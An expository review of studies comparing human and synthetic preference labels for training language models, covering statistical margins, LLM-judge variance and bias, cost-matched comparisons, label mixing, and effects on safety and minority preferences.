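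In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a Mistral model trained with SimPO had an average raw win rate of 33.8% on AlpacaEval 2 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If both copies in the example varied that much, two runs on the same dataset would differ by more than 2 points almost a third of the time. Adding this variation to the paired standard error would widen the interval from ±3.4 points to as much as ±5.2. More prompts would not remove the extra uncertainty, but three training runs per dataset would narrow the interval to about ±4.1. A standard deviation from three runs is only a rough estimate, and GAPO, the other method in the comparison, varied by just 0.5 points.

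Researchers can reduce the effect of seeds by comparing runs that use the same seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calculated the gain from DPO over SFT separately for each of five seeds. The average gain in its main score was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the gain was much larger than its variation between seeds.

The judge is a further source of variation, because it can give different verdicts on the same two answers. *SGDPO* (2025) found that repeated calls varied noticeably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench. Each source of variation calls for a different kind of repetition:

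| Source of variation | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Spread of the paired differences | More prompts |
| Wording of answers | Several answers to each prompt | Average them |
| Training seed | Several training runs on each dataset | Average the runs |
| Judge calls | Several verdicts on the same answers | Average the verdicts |

If the judge gives one verdict per prompt, the paired differences include the judge's random variation. The interval does not account for any consistent bias in the judge, and the team needs human verdicts to correct it. Published error bars often leave out some of these sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be about 1.7 to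 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

### A common opponent or a direct comparison

The team could also drop the common opponent and have the judge compare the two copies' answers directly. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) recommend this for small comparisons. They compared 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, using each in turn as the common opponent. A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against that opponent. With o3, the strongest model, as the opponent, 55% of the comparisons gave no such information. With o3-mini, the best opponent by this measure, 39% still gave none.

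One recommendation for three models is to compare every pair, which takes no more verdicts than comparing each one with an outside opponent. This suits a test of synthetic data because the three models can be the one trained on synthetic data, the one trained on real data, and the SFT model they both started from.

Comparing the two models directly is not always much more precise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 41% and 43% against a common opponent imply that the synthetic-data model would beat the real-data model about 48% of the time. With 805 prompts, the margin of error is 3.5 points, so the direct comparison is about as inconclusive as the paired one. A direct comparison has a much greater advantage if the common opponent would win nearly every time.

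The meaning of a margin also depends on the opponent. If the real-data model beats the opponent 43% of the time, a 3-point shortfall corresponds to the synthetic-data model winning about 47% of direct comparisons with the real-data model. If the real-data model beats the opponent only 5% of the time, the same shortfall corresponds to a direct win rate of about 28%, which is far from parity.

### When verdicts go in a circle

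The two kinds of comparison can also rank the models differently. A judge's preferences may not be transitive, meaning that the judge may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. The synthetic-data model can then beat the real-data model directly but do worse than it against a common opponent.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval are non-transitive. For groups of three models, the judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were non-transitive on 21 to 23% of prompts in every group, mostly because of strong position bias.

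These contradictions largely cancelled out in the overall win rates. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no three where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won about 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%, and this 4-point difference is larger than the 3-point margin in the example. When they used each of the 20 models in turn as the common opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

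Newer judges also struggle with similar answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed with the order of the answers in 7% of pairs. When one model wrote all six, the figure rose to 25%. For GPT-5-Chat, it rose from 14% to 44%. Human verdicts also differed between orders, in 15% and 33% of pairs, though a different person judged each order.

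Feng and colleagues also counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts per question would have to change to make its preferences consistent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the similar answers, the average was 4.1. At least 3.8 of those changes were needed to correct verdicts that depended on the order in which the answers were shown, so circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, added little. Judging each pair in both orders therefore handles most of the inconsistency. Having the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair also reduced the order effect by 16%.

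### What to report before claiming parity

A paper that claims synthetic data matches human data should report:

- the margin, the reason for it, and whether the team set it before seeing the results;
- the number of prompts, the paired difference with its interval, and the correlation between the two models' results;
- the SFT model's score, with the share of the gain only if the real-data model clearly improved on it;
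- the score of every training run, with at least three seeds for each dataset;
- the judge, the number of verdicts per pair, and how often the verdict changed with the order of the answers;
- the direct win rate between the two copies, as well as their win rates against any common opponent;
- the smallest margin the data support, if the result is inconclusive.

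## What direct comparisons have found

Some studies comparing models trained on human and synthetic preferences changed only the labels, others compared whole datasets, and a recent one spent the same amount of money on each kind of data. The best-known results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models that developers have since replaced.

### AI labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues asked people to compare the model trained on PaLM 2's labels (RLAIF) with the one trained on human labels for the same pairs (RLHF), and each of them with the SFT model. They also estimated what the win rates would be if both answers had the same length:

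| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Across all the experiments, three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses, giving about 18,000 ratings of individual responses. The raters' rankings agreed reasonably well, at 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

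The length adjustment is a logistic regression on the ratio of the two answers' lengths. It removed more than half of the RLAIF and RLHF models' gains on summaries. Their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model. The adjustment also moved the direct comparison between RLAIF and RLHF from 50% to 47%, which is surprising because their summaries differed by only three characters on average. Lee and colleagues warn that the regression may not capture how length affects people's choices.

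"RLAIF vs. RLHF" found no significant difference between the two methods on summarization or helpful dialogue, but that alone does not show that they are equally good. The paper reports a p-value of 0.07 for another comparison, in which two win rates on summaries differed by 3 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the same error applies to the 2-point gap between the summarization win rates of RLAIF (71%) and RLHF (73%), the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +1 points. The result would then be inconclusive if equivalence were defined as a difference of less than 3 points.

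A margin based on the benefit of human labels is easier to meet. The stricter rule from medical trials sets the margin at half of the lower 95% limit of that benefit. The RLHF model beat the SFT model 73% of the time, 23 points above an even split. The standard error above implies a margin of error of about 2.4 points on a single win rate, so the lower limit is about 20.6 points. Half of that is about 10, and the RLAIF model would pass. But when the summaries are compared at equal length, the benefit is only 11 points. With the same margin of error, the lower limit is about 8.6 points and half of that is about 4, so a loss of 5 points would be too large. The AI labels produced most of the improvement on summaries, but whether they produced enough depends on how much of the preference for longer summaries reflects better quality.

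PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on summaries far less often than PaLM 2 Large, but the model trained on its labels did nearly as well, beating the SFT model 68% of the time. When Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model and had the small labeller score each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, the win rate rose to 74%. The same method reached 66% on helpful dialogue. The 74% and 66% win rates are slightly above the RLHF model's, but people did not compare those models with the RLHF model directly.

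AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness. People rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the SFT model. The RLAIF model's lead was statistically significant. One plausible reason is that PaLM 2 applied a more consistent standard than the crowdworkers. The RLAIF model may also have simply been less helpful, which the harmless rate cannot rule out.

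Lee and colleagues also read the summaries and found that the RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the RLAIF model sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind test on 70 examples, people's ratings for accuracy, coverage and coherence did not differ significantly between the two models.

### What AlpacaFarm's simulator could predict

*AlpacaFarm* had a different purpose, which was to let researchers try out training methods on cheap simulated labels and then use the best method with human labels. The simulator therefore had to rank the methods correctly, but it did not have to produce good models.

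They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples and had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers labelled the pairs for about $3,000, and the simulated annotators, at $6 per thousand, cost about $60. The team then ran each method in two complete pipelines, one with simulated labels and simulated judges and the other with human labels and human judges. These are the win rates against Davinci003:

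| Model | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (SFT on the best answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differed only in the order of the two plain SFT models, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Including existing models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT raised the correlation to 0.98, but that figure is less relevant because nobody retrained those models and only the judges changed.

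A correlation of 0.94 from six models is unlikely to be luck, since fewer than 1% of random orders would match so well. But it does not show whether simulated labels train equally good models, because doubling every model's shortfall in one column would leave the correlation unchanged. The table does not compare the two PPO models either, because different judges evaluated each one against Davinci003.

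In a smaller experiment, people judged models trained on both kinds of labels. PPO with human labels won 55% of the time, while PPO with the simulator's labels won 43%, slightly below the 44% of the SFT model it started from. In the simulated evaluation, the same kind of training had produced a gain of about 10 points. A researcher who relied only on that evaluation would have concluded that simulated data improved the model, although human judges found no improvement.

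AlpacaFarm tested whether simulated labels reproduce over-optimization, in which PPO runs for too long and finds answers that score well with the reward model but that people like less. With human labels, win rates rose at first and then fell as training continued. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, they kept rising, and choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. The rise and fall reappeared when AlpacaFarm used 13 simulated annotators and deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. Much of the decline came from this added noise.

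Adding noise made the simulator better for comparing methods, but its labels became less useful as training data. PPO trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels reached a 50% win rate with human judges, 7 points higher than with the noisy labels. PPO with human labels scored another 5 points higher, so the consistent GPT-4 labels provided 6 of the 11 points that human labels added. With 805 instructions, the 5-point gap is only just large enough to rule out chance, but it is one of the few results in which human labels won and the judges were people.

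### Fourteen datasets and one model

Neither of those experiments could tell a developer which existing dataset to use. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets and ran 11 benchmarks in six categories. This is a comparison of the best available datasets, which differ in their prompts, responses, labels and size. The table shows the starting model and eight of the datasets:

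| Dataset | Labels | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, separate qualities | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | Model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
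| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback combines prompts from public sources with responses from many models. GPT-4 scored each response on several separate qualities, and choosing the preferred response by the average of those scores worked slightly better than using GPT-4's single overall score (61.0 against 60.3). HelpSteer, whose human annotators also rated qualities separately, matched HH with about a seventeenth as many pairs. This labelling method may therefore explain part of UltraFeedback's success.

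Dataset size does not explain UltraFeedback's lead over HH. When Ivison and colleagues cut HH to the size of UltraFeedback, models trained on UltraFeedback still scored higher, by 61.0 to 57.8 with DPO and 62.2 to 57.9 with PPO.

One paper concluded that synthetic preference datasets generally did better than human ones. The six synthetic entries average 58.6 and the six human ones 55.9, but most of that gap comes from a few datasets. Without the two versions of UltraFeedback and the two sets of Arena votes, the averages are 57.6 and 57.3. These results gave developers in 2024 good reason to choose UltraFeedback, but much less reason to prefer synthetic data in general.

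The two AlpacaFarm datasets come closest to a comparison of labels alone. Training on GPT-4's labels gave an average score 0.7 points higher than training on the human labels, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels, and two models trained with the same setup elsewhere in the study differed by half a point. Both datasets had little effect, leaving the average close to the SFT model's 56.8.

Ivison and colleagues also found that label quality mattered more than response quality. Every run started from the same SFT model, so the responses could affect the result only through DPO.

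### When GPT-4 both labels and judges

GPT-4 chose the better responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 models also judge AlpacaEval, so preference leakage may have raised UltraFeedback's result. Two of the three tests that count towards the instruction-following score are versions of AlpacaEval. The third, IFEval, does not use a judge.

Leaving out the whole category gives a rough idea of how much a biased judge could matter. UltraFeedback averages 62.7 over the other five categories and HH averages 60.6, so UltraFeedback's lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 2.1. A biased judge therefore can't account for most of the lead.

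The lead of GPT-4's labels in the AlpacaFarm pair is more doubtful. Nearly half of it comes from instruction following, where the advantage was only 1.8 points. A model trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels could plausibly gain that much from being scored by a judge related to GPT-4.

### The same budget for people and models

Most of these comparisons don't account for price, the main attraction of synthetic data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data at the same budget. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B with SFT and then DPO, on helpful dialogue and on summaries. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the conversations and responses, and Qwen 3 32B chose the better response by a majority of 32 votes.

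They estimated the cost of a human-labelled pair at $1.30, and of a synthetic one at about 1 cent for dialogue and 2 cents for summaries. The same money therefore buys very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic dialogue pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

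Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which win rates levelled off or fell slightly.

Human data overtook synthetic data only on dialogue, and only with far more money. With 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a newer human dataset than the HelpSteer used by Ivison and colleagues, the Llama and Qwen models passed their best win rates with any amount of synthetic data, but the Olmo model did not. The synthetic data had stopped helping well before $1,000, so buying more would probably not have closed the gap. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the limit was its quality, since every pair came from one small generator and one labeller.

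On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. The Qwen model's win rate started at 41%, fell to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover. With 12,000 pairs it reached 53%, below the rate reached with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data. That money buys roughly as many synthetic pairs as the 12,000 human ones, so the advantage did not come only from the lower price.

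It probably did not come from better labels either. The generator had already been through SFT, while the models in training had not. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses in its data, so the copies trained on synthetic data learned from a finished assistant of about their own size. The copies trained on human data imitated responses from the human datasets, which for summaries date from 2020. The price of 1 or 2 cents covers running the generator but not building it.

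The cost of human labels is also uncertain. The $1.30 is a low estimate based on an older project, and the human labels in *AlpacaFarm* cost only about 30 cents per pair. At that price, 10,000 human pairs would cost $3,000, still several times the budget at which synthetic data levelled off. At $10 a pair, they would cost $100,000.

The judge was gpt-oss-20b, which belongs to a different model family from both the generator and the labeller. It compared each model's answers to 2,048 prompts with the preferred responses in HH and TL;DR. To check the judge, two authors labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On dialogue, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons per task, each of these figures has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the check could easily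 have missed a moderate bias.

Human datasets also vary widely. In this study, one widely used human source did much worse than another, and neither removing duplicates nor restricting the topics fixed the problem. Lee and colleagues had earlier dropped the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit votes, because after correcting for length they found no meaningful improvement from either its human labels or AI labels.

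### Mixing human and AI labels

Simply pooling human and AI labels has not worked well, even though a mixture ought to be better than either if human labels are accurate on average but expensive and AI labels are cheap but biased.

Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. The summarization model trained with it beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained with human labels alone in the same experiment. The difference was not significant, and people who compared the two models directly liked them equally, so adding AI labels brought no visible benefit.

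Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. On average, no mixture clearly beat the better source alone, and several did worse than both. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for the best synthetic run. On dialogue, the mixtures still contained more synthetic pairs than human ones, with a ratio of nearly seven to one when 95% of the money went to human data.

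Pooling treats both kinds of label as if they measured the same thing. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead describes them with separate functions. Let $g$ be the probability that people prefer the first response to the second, and $\tilde g$ the probability that the AI labeller does. The AI labels are biased whenever

$$\tilde g(y_1, y_2 \mid x) \neq g(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$$

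More AI labels improve the estimate of $\tilde g$, but only human labels can show how far $\tilde g$ is from $g$. A reward model trained on the pooled data cannot distinguish reliable labels from unreliable ones.

*DeDPO* (2026) tested a method that corrects for bias in synthetic labels, using human labels for 25% of its pairs and synthetic labels for the rest. The method performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained entirely on human labels, and better than ordinary DPO trained on the same mixture. However, the experiments trained image generators, and the correction may not work as well on text.

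Another approach spends the human labels where the AI labeller is likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on HH and TL;DR. (They are not the team that studied non-transitive verdicts.) The method works in rounds:

1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs again. If it strongly agrees with a label, the label is probably right.
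3. If it strongly disagrees, the label is probably wrong, and the method flips it without asking anyone.
4. People label pairs from the uncertain region in between, starting near the end where mistakes are most common.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the next round begins.

The resulting labels were about as accurate as full human annotation and needed only 6% to 7% as many human labels. Models trained on them with DPO outperformed models trained on the fully human data. This is possible because crowdworkers can mislabel pairs, and a reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs can sometimes correct their mistakes. The method assumes that the AI labeller is right about most easy pairs. Xu and colleagues check this by showing people less than 0.1% of the data before the first round.

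Large developers already combine human and synthetic preference data. Lambert cites NVIDIA, which has used purchased human preferences together with feedback from language models. He also notes that no study has examined the right balance between the two across a broad range of tasks.

### Humanities and social sciences

Human judgment should be most useful in subjects without checkable answers. For *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 210,000 synthetic preference pairs across 14 fields, including history, law and literature. They trained Qwen3-8B on this dataset and on ten existing or reproduced ones, using up to 210,000 pairs from each, and tested it on 17 benchmarks.

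The study does not compare synthetic data with human preferences, because none of its ten datasets contains human choices between two answers. WritingPrompts is the only one that people wrote, and it consists of stories written in response to prompts on Reddit. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and the other eight datasets are synthetic. UltraFeedback is also much smaller than 210,000 pairs.

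BridgeAlign starts from documents on the web. A Qwen model writes an instruction that each document could answer, then writes its own answer to that instruction. Peng and colleagues turned these documents into preference pairs in three ways:

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Writing, emotion, role-play and social tests | Knowledge and instruction tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
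| UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| WritingPrompts | 62.9 | 60.7 | 61.7 |
| SynthQuestions, the best of the ten | 64.6 | 60.6 | 62.4 |
| BridgeAlign, web document always preferred | 60.5 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| BridgeAlign, higher-scoring document preferred | 63.5 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| BridgeAlign, with a slightly worsened copy rejected | 65.4 | 61.2 | 63.1 |

In the second of the three BridgeAlign rows, Qwen scores the documents on a 12-part quality rubric. In the third, Qwen makes the better document slightly less moving, original or deep, so the model in training has to learn from a small difference.

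Always marking the web document as the preferred text made the model slightly worse than before training. The training loss fell unusually fast, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise who wrote a text instead of what made it good. The result suggests that human authorship is a poor substitute for human judgment, but it is not evidence against human labels, because nobody had compared the documents.

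Using the rubric, Qwen gave its own document the higher score in 77.6% of cases, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrated its own writing. When they checked the rubric against 20 human annotators, Qwen agreed with the majority 86% of the time. But the model wrote all of the documents in that check, so it could not show whether Qwen was biased against human writing.

WritingPrompts' small lead over UltraFeedback also depends on one of the 20 results averaged into the overall score. On that test, a quiz on emotional intelligence, WritingPrompts scored 63.75 and UltraFeedback 55.00. Without it, UltraFeedback would be slightly ahead.

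Peng and colleagues then had three people compare two models' answers to 120 prompts in a blind test. One was BridgeAlign's best model, and the other was trained with Self-Rewarding, a method in which a model judges its own responses. BridgeAlign won 50% of the comparisons, lost 31% and tied 19%. The 19-point lead has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is probably real but could be small. Both models were trained on synthetic data, and no human test compared BridgeAlign with a model trained on human preferences.

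BridgeAlign's longer texts do not seem to explain its lead over the Self-Rewarding model. Peng and colleagues stopped training BridgeAlign early, after about as much text as the Self-Rewarding model was trained on, and it still led by 64.8 to 63.8 on the writing, emotion, role-play and social tests. The two were level on knowledge and instructions.

### Safety, expert fields and minority preferences

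Human labels have made models both safer and less safe. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, HH raised the safety score from 91.8 to 93.1, while 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena cut it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues infer that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The instructions probably matter too, because HH's crowdworkers had to look for harm in part of the data, whereas Arena's voters choose the answer they like. Someone who asks for something risky may well vote against a refusal.

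The size of the safety drop also depended on the training method. With the 2023 votes, the safety score fell to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. The two vote datasets still gave better instruction-following scores than any other human dataset in the experiment. A developer could combine them with separate safety data, but should not expect people's everyday choices to make a model cautious.

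For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend labels from trained human experts, because an AI labeller could pass on its biases where mistakes do serious harm. None of the experiments above compared experts' labels with AI labels on medical or legal advice. Xu and colleagues point out that the pairs an AI labeller finds hard are often the ones that matter most in a specialised task. A labeller can therefore have a high average agreement rate but still fail on the cases an expert would be hired to judge.

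The experiments were also almost entirely in English. A labeller that agrees with English-speaking crowdworkers may be less reliable at judging tone or politeness in Korean or Swahili, and these results don't show how much less.

Synthetic labels can erase minority preferences, and better accuracy would not solve this. Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones. If one person labels each pair, about 30% of the labels favour the short answer, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward difference of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ between the two answers. If a model labels the pairs and always follows the majority, it never labels the short answer as preferred, and the reward difference grows for as long as training continues. Banerjee and colleagues' majority of 32 votes has the same tendency, because it reduces a split vote to a single label.

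Human labels record the minority's preferences, but ordinary training may not carry them over to the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the solution behind DPO multiplies the odds of a detailed answer over a short one by $e^{0.85/0.1}$, or nearly 5,000. A model trained on either kind of label would then almost always write the detailed answer. Its overall win rate could still be high, so a researcher who cares about the 30% minority would have to report their verdicts separately.
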